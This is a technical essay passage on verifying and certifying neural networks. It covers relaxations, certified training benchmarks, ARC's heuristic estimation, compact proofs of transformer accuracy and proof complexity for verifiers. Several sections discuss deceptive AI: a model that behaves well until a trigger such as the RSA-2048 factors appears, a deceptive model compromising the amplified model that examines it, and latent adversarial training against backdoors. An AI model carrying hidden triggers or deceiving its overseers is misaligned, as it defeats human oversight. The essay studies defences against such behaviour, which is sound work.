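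The first is discontinuity. For example, a verifier might need an upper bound on −a, where a = ReLU(x + c) is a single neuron and x lies between −1 and 1. CROWN uses a ≥ 0 if the neuron's input range extends at least as far below zero as above it, and a ≥ x + c otherwise. The bound on −a is therefore 0 when c is zero or slightly negative, but 1 − c, or almost 1, when c is slightly positive. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump. The interval bound is 0 in both cases.

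The second is sensitivity to the weights. Wong and Kolter's bound is continuous, but it multiplies slopes of the form u/(u − l) through the layers. Every slope depends on the weights of earlier layers, so the bound can curve sharply as training changes those weights. Jovanović and colleagues tried to fix the relaxations and found that improving one property often made another worse.

Later work supports their explanation. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) describes training on a loss that is, in effect, averaged over small random changes to the weights, which turns jumps in the loss into slopes. With this smoothing, tight relaxations trained better networks than the leading methods did on the same architecture in many settings. The usual disadvantage of tight relaxations therefore comes at least partly from the optimizer.

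### Mixing attacks with bounds

Most recent methods keep the intervals but use less of them. The simplest, MTL-IBP, minimizes

> (1 − α) × (loss under attack) + α × (interval loss).

In the small network, the attack term has no effect on w, so even a small α lowers w. Melis and colleagues varied α between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet. As they reduced α, accuracy on unaltered images rose. Verified accuracy, the share of images classified correctly and proved robust, rose at first and then fell steeply.

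Other methods combine attacks and intervals differently. SABR computes intervals over a small box around an adversarial input instead of over all of S. TAPS computes intervals for the first layers and then runs a gradient attack inside the resulting box of activations. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, starts with a "teacher" network trained on attacks. It trains a second network to give the same output on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the unaltered one, and adds the interval loss. CC-Dist, by De Palma, also uses a teacher but matches the activations just before the last layer.

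A mixed loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. A separate verifier, usually based on branch and bound, provides the proof after training, and it is sound regardless of how the network was trained.

### Verified accuracy in 2026

The table gives the highest verified accuracies in three comparisons published in 2026, by Melis and colleagues, Kaulen and colleagues, and De Palma. The last column shows the accuracy on unaltered images of a network trained only on attacks. All figures are percentages.

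| Images and allowed change | Method | Correct | Verified | Correct, trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25 | 98.53 | 99.47 |
| Digits, 0.3 | Intervals, retuned | 98.52 | 94.00 | 99.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 88.67 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84 | 40.39 | 73.55 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, ReLU networks only | AD-CERT | 53.69 | 35.84 | 73.55 |
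| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.75 | 30.67 | 46.78 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62 | 14.12 | 40.30 |

Small differences between these training methods' results mean little. Kaulen and colleagues ran an automated search over the training settings of four older methods and found that most had been badly tuned. Better settings raised SABR's verified accuracy on TinyImageNet from 20.96% to 28.86%, a larger gain than most papers report for new methods. As is common in the field, Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings using the test images, which inflates the results. When they used separate CIFAR-10 images to choose the settings, the networks did worse.

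There has been almost no progress with ReLU networks at 8/255. Interval training alone reaches 35.28%, about half a percentage point below AD-CERT. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger distances has stalled, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at those distances.

SortNet does better with a different design that limits how fast the output can change. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L for the whole network. In the original small network, each of the two linear layers has constant √2 for ordinary Euclidean distance, so L is 2. The corners of the square are √2 from the centre, so the output is at most 2√2, the same bound that the squares of a and b gave.

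On a normally trained deep network, this product is usually far too large to be useful, so designers build every layer with a constant of 1. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying an input then takes a single run of the network, because dividing the gap between the two highest scores by a known constant gives a safe distance. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained such networks with one to two billion parameters and report gains of up to 8 percentage points in verified accuracy on ImageNet. They measure changes to the input by Euclidean distance, so their results are not comparable with those in the table.

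### The cost in accuracy

The table's last column shows the main objection to certified training. At 8/255, the AD-CERT network's accuracy on unaltered images is nearly 20 percentage points lower than its teacher's. Its accuracy under attack is also lower, at 36.69% compared with the teacher's 41.99%. If known attacks are a good guide to real ones, the network's owner gains a proof but has a network that is both less accurate and less robust.

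Defenders of certified training can reply that testing against known attacks has often overestimated robustness, and that the teacher's 41.99% could fall when someone invents a better attack. The certified network's accuracy under any allowed attack cannot fall below 35.84%, which is less than a point under its score against today's attacks. The loss of accuracy from certified training is also shrinking for small changes. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, interval training alone gave 67.49% correct and 55.99% verified, while SABR, as retuned by Kaulen and colleagues, reaches 81.96% and 64.11%. On digits the loss is below one point. The reply is good for small changes but much weaker at 8/255, where years of work have hardly raised the verified figure and the loss is large, at a fifth of all images.

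### Descriptions in place of inputs

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a similar idea for AI systems whose failures don't involve small changes to an image. The aim is a model that may make honest mistakes but never behaves unacceptably, for example by deceiving its operators. An adversary searches for inputs that cause unacceptable behavior, and training penalizes the model for that behavior.

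The adversary may be unable to produce the dangerous input. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) discusses Christiano's example of a model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. The adversary cannot produce such an input during training, but someone may publish the factors after the model is in use.

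Christiano's solution is to let the adversary submit a pseudo-input, which describes a situation without supplying it. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a pseudo-input. He sets two conditions:

- It must still be easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input.
- If the model behaves unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find one easily.

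A loose relaxation violates the first condition. At t = 3 the original small network is robust, but the interval search still finds a violation, and changing w can remove it only by making the network less responsive to x2. Searching the exact set of attacks violates the second condition, because the search can take exponential time. Even a safe model would fail on a pseudo-input such as "the inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because the description includes the failure. Christiano excludes such pseudo-inputs for the same reason that one would tighten a relaxation.

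Hubinger turned the proposal into a training penalty. Let M be the model and Amp(M) a more capable version of it, such as M working with human help. Amp(M) names a pseudo-input α on which M is especially likely to act unacceptably, then judges whether M would do so. In the first version, the penalty is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The second version also takes account of how likely the situation is:

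> penalty = P(α occurs in use) × P(M acts unacceptably, given α).

This removes the need to ban unreasonable descriptions, since an unlikely situation adds little to the penalty. But the product is the probability that α occurs and M acts unacceptably, which can't exceed the total probability of unacceptable behaviour. Unlike the loss in certified training, the product is therefore a lower bound on that total, even if Amp(M) estimates both probabilities perfectly. It equals the total only if α covers essentially every situation in which M would misbehave.

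Hubinger also requires that a model which passes the test be reasonably easy to find. This matters because good weights can exist without gradient descent reaching them, as the results with tight relaxations show. Amp(M) is also built from the model it examines, so a deceptive M might compromise the examination, a problem that image verification doesn't have. Hubinger's plan relies on tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, and on catching the problem before M can deceive Amp(M).

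### Disturbing the hidden activations

Latent adversarial training does not need descriptions of the situations it prepares a model for. It runs the model up to a hidden layer, then uses gradient steps to find the change to the activations there, within a size limit, that makes the final output worst. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite this change. The changed activations are meant to stand in for situations that nobody can construct. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues reported in 2024 that the method helped remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour, from language models without knowledge of the trigger.

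In the small network, the input (1, 0) makes both activations 1. If the method can change each activation by up to 0.5, it finds a = b = 1.5 and an output of 3, which is exactly the triangle relaxation's spurious attack.

But the method gives no certificate, because the disturbed activations may not include all those that real attacks produce. For example, starting from (0, 0), where both activations are 0, the same changes produce an output of at most 1, although a real input produces 2. The gradient search may also miss the worst change within its limits. TAPS avoids the first problem by using interval bounds to build a box that contains every activation a real input can produce, then attacking that box. It still searches the box by gradient steps, so a verifier has to check the network after training.

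## The case that worst-case proof asks too much

Christiano also founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to account for every interaction between the parts of a network, including those that have nothing to do with why the network works. Each interaction adds an error term, and the proof has to assume that every term takes its worst value.

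The triangle relaxation's spurious attack on the two-neuron network is a small example, because both activations are too high and both errors push the output up. Suppose a network has 10,000 neurons and each can contribute an error of 0.01 in either direction. If the signs were independent coin tosses, the total error would typically be about 1. But the enlarged search can give all the errors the same sign, for a total of 100, and a proof has to rule out that attack too.

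To rule out the worst case, one has to prove that the errors don't line up. Mathematicians find it very hard to prove that a pattern is absent. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, although almost everyone believes it. ARC gives a similar example from an image network, in which a neuron that detects curves feeds a second neuron. To prove anything about the second neuron, one would have to rule out another neuron that cancels the first, even if nobody has seen any sign of one.

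Worst-case proof is sometimes easier than ARC's examples suggest. Random weights have as little structure as weights can have, yet the semidefinite program of Raghunathan and colleagues bounded the output of a random network with one hidden layer to within a constant factor. The largest eigenvalue of a matrix limits how strongly its entries can act together in any direction, and it can be computed quickly. With more hidden layers, though, the same program usually gives a loose bound.

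### Proofs about finding the largest number

The most direct evidence comes from a project that ARC funded. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the about 16.8 million possible inputs.

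The researchers first worked out how the networks find the largest number. A transformer gives each number it reads a weight, called attention, and combines the numbers' contributions in proportion to their weights. In these networks, raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates, and the network copies it to the output. A direct path from the last number to the output has very little effect.

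They then used this knowledge to prove lower bounds on accuracy. Each proof combines a general theorem, that a certain calculation on the weights never returns more than the true accuracy, with a record of running that calculation. The record makes up nearly all of the proof, so they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. The cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the network closer to a wrong answer than the worst of them repeated. So if the network is right on the simpler sequences made from an input's numbers, it is also right on that input. The number of cases grows with the cube of the range of numbers, however long the sequence is.

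Shorter proofs can't check every such triple, so they search parts of the network separately and add up the worst results. Suppose one part contributes k and another contributes −k, where k depends on the last number and ranges from 0 to 10. The sum is always 0, but separate searches return 0 and −10, which gives a bound of −10, because the two results come from different last numbers. Interval arithmetic produces the same error when it adds x to −x. Gross and colleagues reduce the error by first taking one part's average effect for each value of the last number and moving it into the other part. In this example, both parts become zero and the bound is exact.

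| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9 |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3 |
| Sub-cubic, without moving averages | 2 million | 34.9 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2 |
| Sub-cubic with low-rank approximations | 2 million | 61.0 |
| The same, cheapest version | 2 million | 28.3 |

The accuracies are averages over the 151 networks, and the operation counts are rounded to powers of two. The last two proofs save nothing at this size and become advantageous only as the network and the range of numbers grow.

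The cubic proof is a success because it is about 4 million times shorter than the brute-force proof, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The cubic proof for these networks took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

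The shorter proofs support ARC's objection. Attention scores form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the network might attend to. One pattern, that larger numbers score higher, accounts for almost all of the table. It is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern, so a proof can keep it and bound the small remainder.

But the table is the product of four matrices. Approximating each matrix separately avoids multiplying them out, but leaves a small remainder in each. Bounding the error for the worst possible combination of these remainders gives a figure orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the accuracy bound worthless. Gross and colleagues found no pattern in the remainders that would explain why their combined effect is so small. They call the remainders structureless noise, and suspect that in many networks no short explanation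 exists.

Multiplying the matrices in this small network shows that the errors stay small. There may be no such check for a deep network with nonlinear layers. Gross and colleagues themselves suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens, which is ARC's approach.

They prefer to see a weak bound as a measure of how poorly people understand a network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise treats the method as a way to grade explanations by the length and tightness of the proofs they yield. The data partly support this view. Among proofs that relied on the single pattern in the attention scores, bounds tended to be tighter for networks that followed the pattern more closely. Across all the proofs, however, those that used more understanding had looser bounds, because they used it to shorten the proof, which discards detail.

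These are bounds on average accuracy, whereas the certificates in earlier sections concern robustness to perturbation. A network with a proved accuracy of 95.3% could still fail on almost 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and an attacker could choose any of them. The proofs split the inputs into groups and bound each one, so they also yield guarantees for other distributions of valid sequences. But they give no guarantee against an attacker who uses only sequences from the unproved groups.

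### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which is a best guess based on the assumption that a network has no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For the digits of π, the best guess is that each digit has a probability of one tenth, and this can be revised if someone finds a pattern. ARC hopes to become confident in such guesses by searching thoroughly for structure, without having to consider every structure that might exist.

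ARC applied this idea to the same transformers, following the steps of the cubic proof but approximating the error terms instead of bounding them. It reports that the estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did. The comparison favors the estimates, because they may err in either direction, while a lower bound must never exceed the true accuracy. A simpler method, testing such a network on 10,000 random inputs, would give its accuracy to within about 0.03 percentage points.

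An explanation should also show why a network behaves as it does, and ARC scores this with a method it calls surprise accounting. The score is the number of bits needed to state the explanation plus the number still needed to account for the behaviour. In ARC's example, a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs always outputs "true". With no explanation, accounting for this takes one bit for each of the 256 possible inputs. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three times out of four on random inputs, takes 1 bit and reduces the total to about 107. Noticing that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other explains all the outputs, for a total of 23 bits. The best explanation here is also a proof, but ARC does not require explanations to be proofs.

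In 2025 ARC turned to a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding what networks output. The idea is to calculate how a whole distribution of inputs passes through the network. For the two-neuron network, let x1 and x2 be independent and follow the standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). Then x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are also Gaussian, each with variance 2. The average of a ReLU applied to such a variable is 1/√π, or about 0.564. Adding the averages for the two neurons gives the network's average output, about 1.128, without running the network on any inputs.

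After the first layer, the activations are no longer Gaussian. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer's activations by their cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a Gaussian distribution. The algorithm updates the cumulants at each layer and ignores those above a chosen order K. For random networks with n neurons per layer, the mean squared error falls like 1/n^K as n grows.

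The method worked well on random networks. Wu and colleagues proved that, when the number of layers is fixed and the required error is small enough, it needs less computation than sampling by a factor of n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but their experiments used ReLUs. In tests with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for the same computation. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, they were less accurate than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

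The gains for rare events, which random sampling easily misses, matter more for safety. Using about as much computation as it takes to run 5,695 random samples, the cumulant method estimated probabilities near 2 in a million with a relative error below 30%. It remained the best of the methods tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

### Where an estimate can fail

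All these results are for networks with random weights. Training selects weights that work together, so the assumption that weights are unrelated no longer holds. Wu and colleagues list trained and adversarially chosen networks as open problems. When they used their estimates to train a small network to copy another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

An earlier version of the approach was less successful on trained language models. In his thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Gabriel Wu (2025) estimated the probability of rare outputs. Calculations based on the models' activations beat plain sampling, but importance sampling beat both. Importance sampling actively looks for inputs that are likely to produce the rare output, then corrects for having favoured them.

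An assumption of independence can also be very wrong. Wu gives the example of counting completed Sudoku grids, in which every row, column and block must contain each digit once. Treating the 27 requirements as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 grids. Taking better account of the blocks raises it to about 15,000, but the true number is about 7 × 10^21. Such an estimate can be far off even when the arithmetic is correct, because it leaves out relations between the requirements.

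Adversarial inputs are a particularly hard case for the assumption that small changes mostly cancel, because attackers work to violate it. Suppose a score is the sum of 3,072 pixel values, each with a weight of 1 or −1. Changing every pixel by ε in a random direction typically alters the score by about 55ε, because most of the changes cancel. An attacker can choose the directions so that every change pushes the score the same way, altering it by 3,072ε. A robustness proof therefore has to allow for input changes that line up. It goes too far only when it also allows errors inside the network to line up in ways that no input could cause.

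Even a perfect probability estimate does not rule out a rare attack. In the two-neuron network with t = 2, every input with x1 = 1 is an attack. These inputs form one edge of the square, so the probability of drawing one uniformly at random is exactly zero. An estimate of zero would be correct, but an attacker could still submit (1, 0). Estimates are more useful when the danger is a rare failure in ordinary use, which is ARC's main concern. Even then, the assumed distribution must resemble the inputs the network will receive.

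If a sound verifier cannot analyze a network well enough to prove it safe, it leaves the question open, whereas an estimator that misses some structure may report that a dangerous network is safe. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than running it would. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, efficiently examining the finished network would be no more useful than running it. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record structure as it forms.

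That part of the plan is far from ready. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher acknowledges that the group does not fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure to produce good small examples would be a serious warning sign. For now, ARC has a strong method for random networks but no comparable replacement for a robustness certificate on a trained network.

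### A proof of too little

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that even when a proof succeeds, a certificate for small perturbations may reveal little about security.

The main objection is that a certificate does not show whether the network's answer is correct. Researchers can check this when they measure verified accuracy, because they know the right class of each test image. In use, nobody knows the right class, so a certificate shows only that the network's answer stays the same for all inputs near the one it received. That input may already be an attack, and it can still get a certificate if it lies far enough inside the region that the network assigns to the wrong class. Even a useless classifier that gives every input the same answer can be certified on every input.

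The shape of the certified set also matters, because a certificate that covers large changes under one measure can cover only small ones under another. Suppose a certificate covers every change to a CIFAR-10 image with a Euclidean length below 0.5, where colour values run from 0 to 1. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values equally reaches that length when each value has changed by only 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Such a certificate usually doesn't cover rotating or shifting the image. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers who can see the certificates learn where not to search, so they advise showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

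They fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other defences, and call the result security theatre. They acknowledge the objection that partial protection is better than none, but think a false sense of safety could outweigh that benefit. Their evidence for this claim about how people behave is mostly an analogy with privacy guarantees, which companies have an incentive to use as advertising.

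The technical points are sound, but they concern the choice of specification. If the original image was correctly classified and the attacker stays within the certified set, the certificate rules out an attack. A heuristic estimate over the same set would have all the same problems. A wider set would solve some of them, but it would make a proof harder to find, which brings back ARC's objection.

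### Replies from those who favour guarantees

ARC's argument is strongest against a single proof that a large, general-purpose network will never behave dangerously. Many supporters of guarantees want a narrower one. In a 2024 proposal for "guaranteed safe AI" by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, a verifier checks an AI system against a safety specification and a mathematical model of the world. The verifier might check a plan or a small controller that a large network produced, without proving anything about the large network itself. Reluplex's results on small aircraft networks show that narrow proofs are possible.

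This shifts much of the difficulty to writing the specification and the model of the world, and a proof is only as relevant as those are. Engineers can write both reasonably well for avoiding a collision between two aircraft. Nobody has a comparable specification for a general assistant, and a heuristic method that estimates the probability of a catastrophe would need a definition of catastrophe too.

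Another reply is to build networks whose errors cannot compound. The LipNeXt networks of Hu and colleagues do this by limiting every layer's Lipschitz constant to 1, so errors from successive layers at worst add up instead of multiplying. Since these networks are very large, ARC's claim cannot be true of every property of every large network. But they have a special design, and the property concerns small changes to an image. Certified training has a similar advantage but often reduces accuracy. Neither approach helps verify an existing network that wasn't designed for proof.

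The last reply is that computers will write the proofs. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies by hand. Repeating that for each new model would be impractical, but the same strategies applied to all 151 networks and to another 604 trained on longer sequences or a wider range of numbers. Automated search could find such strategies faster, and because a simple program can check the resulting proof, nobody would have to trust the system that found it.

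How much this helps depends on why short proofs are missing. If they exist and people have failed to find them, better search may solve the problem. But if no short argument can explain why the errors in a large network stay small, every tight proof is long, and faster search won't shorten it. Gross and colleagues' results fit either explanation. Their cubic proof was short because people found a pattern, but they looked for a pattern in the noise in the attention scores and found none.

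## How long certificates must be and how they are checked

People use relaxations partly in the hope of shorter proofs, because it should take less work to show that a large, simple set contains no attack than to show the same for a complicated one. How much shorter the proof gets depends on the network and the proof system, but a limit from complexity theory probably applies to every proof system.

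### A limit on all proof systems

A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a program can check quickly and whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Deciding whether a ReLU network has an attack is in NP because the attack itself is the proof. If the network has an attack, it has one for some fixed pattern of on and off neurons. Finding an attack for that pattern is a linear program, and a linear program that has a solution has one whose numbers are of moderate length. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is also NP-complete, meaning that one can translate every other problem in NP into it.

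A network is robust when the answer to "Does an adversarial input exist?" is "no". The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. If every robust network had a short certificate, the translation would give every "no" answer in NP a short proof too, and NP would equal coNP, as Isac and colleagues point out in their 2022 work on proof production. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ. If they are right, every possible proof system needs very long certificates for some robust networks.

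We can't tell from this argument which networks those are, and they may look nothing like the ones people train. To learn more, we have to choose a particular proof system and find statements that are hard to prove in it, as researchers in proof complexity have done for logical formulas.

### Pigeons and parities

The best-known example is the pigeonhole principle, which states that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have one of n holes to themselves. The formula that encodes it has a variable for each pigeon-hole pair, equal to 1 if that pigeon sits in that hole and 0 otherwise. Its clauses require every pigeon to sit in some hole and forbid any two pigeons to share one. A proof has to show that no assignment satisfies every clause.

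Resolution is a proof system with a single rule, which derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". Beyersdorff, Kasche and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Algebraic Proof Systems for QBF*, describe it as essentially equivalent to the clause learning that modern SAT solvers use. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle grow exponentially with the number of holes. Roughly speaking, resolution has no efficient way to count, so a proof has to go through the possible arrangements of pigeons in holes.

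Cutting planes is a proof system that can express counting arguments, so it has a short proof that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit in n holes without sharing. It treats clauses as linear inequalities, which can be added, divided and rounded. Let p, q and r be the variables for placing three pigeons in the same hole. The clauses give p + q ≤ 1, p + r ≤ 1 and q + r ≤ 1. Adding them and dividing by 2 gives p + q + r ≤ 1.5, and since the left side is a whole number, it is at most 1. Repeating this for larger groups shows that each hole holds at most one pigeon, so the n holes together hold at most n pigeons.

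Sum-of-squares proves the same fact about a hole in one line. Let s be the sum of the variables for that hole. Each variable equals its own square, and the product of any two of them is zero because two pigeons cannot share the hole. Hence s² = s, and

> 1 − s = (1 − s)² ≥ 0.

Linear programming fails here because it lacks the rounding step. With three pigeons and two holes, it can satisfy every inequality by setting every variable to 1/2, which puts half of each pigeon in each hole.

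Parity constraints are hard for sum-of-squares. Suppose that x + y, y + z and x + z must all be odd. Their total must then be odd, but it equals 2(x + y + z), which is even. Gaussian elimination finds such contradictions by adding equations modulo 2, and it needs about n³ steps for n variables. But Dima Grigoriev proved in 2001 that some systems of parity constraints need sum-of-squares proofs whose degree grows in proportion to n. In these systems, deriving any contradiction requires combining a great many equations, and the intermediate sums involve many variables. A low-degree pseudo-expectation can pass all its tests without revealing the contradiction, because it can give the right value to every parity that follows from a few equations and treat all the others as fair coin tosses.

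How a formula is written also affects the length of the proof. According to Beyersdorff and colleagues, sum-of-squares is exponentially weaker when "not x" is written as 1 − x than when it has its own variable. One reason is that a product of k factors like 1 − x expands into 2^k terms.

### Formulas inside networks

One can build any of these formulas into a ReLU network. Each logical variable becomes an input that the attacker may set anywhere between 0 and 1. For a clause such as "x or y or not z", add the neuron

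> ReLU(1 − x − y − (1 − z)),

which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The attacker could still choose values such as 1/2, so the network also needs a penalty. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. Let the violation be minus the sum of the clause neurons, minus K times the sum of these distances, where K is the number of clauses.

Moving an input to the nearer of 0 and 1 raises each clause neuron by at most the distance moved, and the penalty falls by at least as much as the attacker loses from this. The attacker therefore does best with inputs that are all 0 or 1. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the largest violation is 0, which counts as an attack. Otherwise it is at most −1, and the network is robust.

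For three pigeons and two holes, the network is robust, but the triangle relaxation allows a spurious attack with every input at 1/2, the same half-pigeon solution as before. At that point the neuron ReLU(2x − 1) outputs 0 in the real network, but the triangle permits 1/2, so the penalty disappears. All the clause neurons output 0, and the relaxed violation is 0.

A case-splitting verifier settles each case with linear programming, which can add up inequalities in ways that resolution cannot, so Haken's theorem does not prove that such a verifier needs exponentially many cases for large pigeonhole networks. To extend the theorem to these verifiers, one would have to show how to turn any short verifier proof into a short resolution proof. The theorems above show that one proof system can need enormous proofs of a fact that another proves easily, but they concern logical formulas, and none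 of them proves a corresponding result for network verifiers.

### Low degree, enormous numbers

For sum-of-squares, people often use the degree as a measure of length, because a proof of fixed degree has a manageable number of terms. But the numbers in those terms can be enormous. Consider the constraints

> x1 ≥ 1/2, x2 ≥ x1², x3 ≥ x2², …, x11 ≥ x10², x11 ≤ 0.

These constraints have no solution. The smallest possible values are 1/2, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, so x11 is at least 2^−1024, which is positive. There is a degree-2 certificate that writes −1 as a combination of the constraints and some squares. Substituting the smallest possible values shows how large its numbers must be. Every constraint except the last holds at this point, so only the last one can make a negative contribution. Its multiplier times 2^−1024 must be at least 1, so the multiplier is at least 2^1024, which is just too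 large for the standard 64-bit format in which most programs store numbers.

Each further variable doubles the number of digits. A higher degree does not reduce this number, because all the variables are at most 1 at this point, so the coefficients must still add up to as much. Beyersdorff and colleagues use a similar substitution for quantified formulas, in which "for all" and "there exists" apply to true-or-false variables. They show that, for one very simple false formula with n variables, the proof needs exponentially many terms if every coefficient in it is 1 or −1.

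These constraints don't come from a ReLU network, where bounds on the activations may keep the numbers smaller. Still, limiting the degree alone does not guarantee that a certificate is short enough to write down.

### Questioning a liar

Pavel Pudlák and Samuel Buss described proof length as the length of an interrogation. Someone falsely claims to know an assignment that satisfies a formula, which for a robust network would mean claiming to know an attack. A questioner, called the Prover, asks the liar yes-or-no questions about the assignment. The Prover wins when a single step of logic shows that the answers contradict each other.

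In the two-neuron network with t = 3, the liar claims to have an input whose output is at least 3. The Prover asks whether neuron a is on. If the liar says no, linear reasoning already gives a contradiction. If the liar says yes, the Prover asks about b, and either answer leads to a contradiction. The Prover needs at most two questions, and the three possible conversations correspond to the three cases of the case-splitting proof.

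Pudlák and Buss related this game to Frege systems, the ordinary textbook systems of propositional logic. If a proof has size s, the Prover can win in a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of s by binary search through the proof's lines. Conversely, if a strategy always wins in r rounds and its questions are not too long, it yields a proof whose size is exponential in r. One can therefore show that every proof is long by describing a liar who lasts for many rounds. Such a liar resembles a spurious attack, since the answers pass every short test although no real input matches them.

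*Efficient Adversaries* (Khaniki, Pich and Sokolov, 2026) examines how much computation the liar needs. For the pigeonhole principle with n holes and 2^(n^(1/5)) pigeons, the paper constructs a liar that needs only modest computation and bases its answers on randomly chosen partial assignments of pigeons to holes. This liar avoids contradiction with probability at least 9/10 against any resolution proof shorter than an exponential in n^(1/4). The paper also constructs efficient liars for several other known results, though some need more computation.

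Their other main result concerns Extended Frege, a stronger system in which proofs can introduce abbreviations for long formulas. The natural candidates for formulas that are hard to prove in this system state that no small circuit can solve the satisfiability problem. A liar would claim to have such a circuit. Khaniki and colleagues prove that if no such circuits exist, then for every efficient liar there is an Extended Frege proof, short relative to the formula, that exposes it nearly half the time. So a liar whose effort is modest relative to the questions cannot establish that these formulas need long Extended Frege proofs. The theorem does not cover other formulas, or liars whose effort is modest only relative to the formula, which is far longer than the questions.

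Nobody has yet shown that any family of true statements requires Extended Frege proofs whose length grows faster than every fixed power of the statement's size. So if certificates could use all of Extended Frege, no known theorem would rule out the possibility that every robust network has a short one. Most experts would be astonished if this were true, and finding the short certificates would be a separate problem.

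### How a wider threat model lengthens a certificate

A wider threat model can also make a certificate longer for a different reason. If we centre the threat model for the same two-neuron network at (2, 0) and let the attacker change each input by up to r, the inputs to both neurons range from 2 − 2r to 2 + 2r.

While r is at most 1, both neurons are always on and the output is 2·x1. At r = 0.5, the linear bound is 5, which is exact, and the whole proof is

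> 5 − a − b = 2(2.5 − x1).

Once r exceeds 1, both neurons are unstable. The true maximum is 4 + 2r, but the triangle relaxation gives 3 + 3r, so the gap is r − 1. At r = 2, the true maximum is 8 and the relaxation's bound is 9. To prove that the output stays below 8.5, a verifier that splits on neurons needs three cases: a off, a on with b off, and both on. Splitting on a alone is not enough, because the relaxation still allows an output of 9 at (4, 2).

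The longer certificate proves more because it also rules out every attack with a smaller r. In larger networks too, a wider threat model makes more neurons unstable. Each unstable neuron loosens the relaxation, and the verifier compensates by checking more cases.

### Marabou's proof trees

The case-splitting verifier Marabou can record its search as a certificate, so researchers have been able to measure how long these certificates are. Isac and colleagues store the record as a tree. Each internal node splits on a neuron, and each leaf holds multipliers that show, by Farkas' lemma, that its case contains no attack.

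In this format the multipliers apply to the network's equations. When both neurons of the original small network are on, and y is the output, the equations are

> x1 + x2 − a = 0
>
> x1 − x2 − b = 0
>
> a + b − y = 0.

The list at this leaf is (1, 1, 1). Adding the equations gives 2·x1 − y = 0. The checker then sets each variable to the limit that makes the left side largest. Since x1 is at most 1 and y is at least 3, the left side is at most −1, so it cannot be zero.

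The checker also confirms that each split covers both states of a neuron. Checking the proof is much simpler than searching for it, because the checker only walks through the tree and adds up equations.

Marabou constantly tightens the limits on its variables, and a complete log of these steps would fill the memory. So for each variable, it keeps one list of multipliers for the current lower limit and one for the upper limit, and rewrites them whenever a limit improves. Some steps don't follow from linear equations. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, so is its input. Marabou stores each of these steps as a lemma, along with the rule it used.

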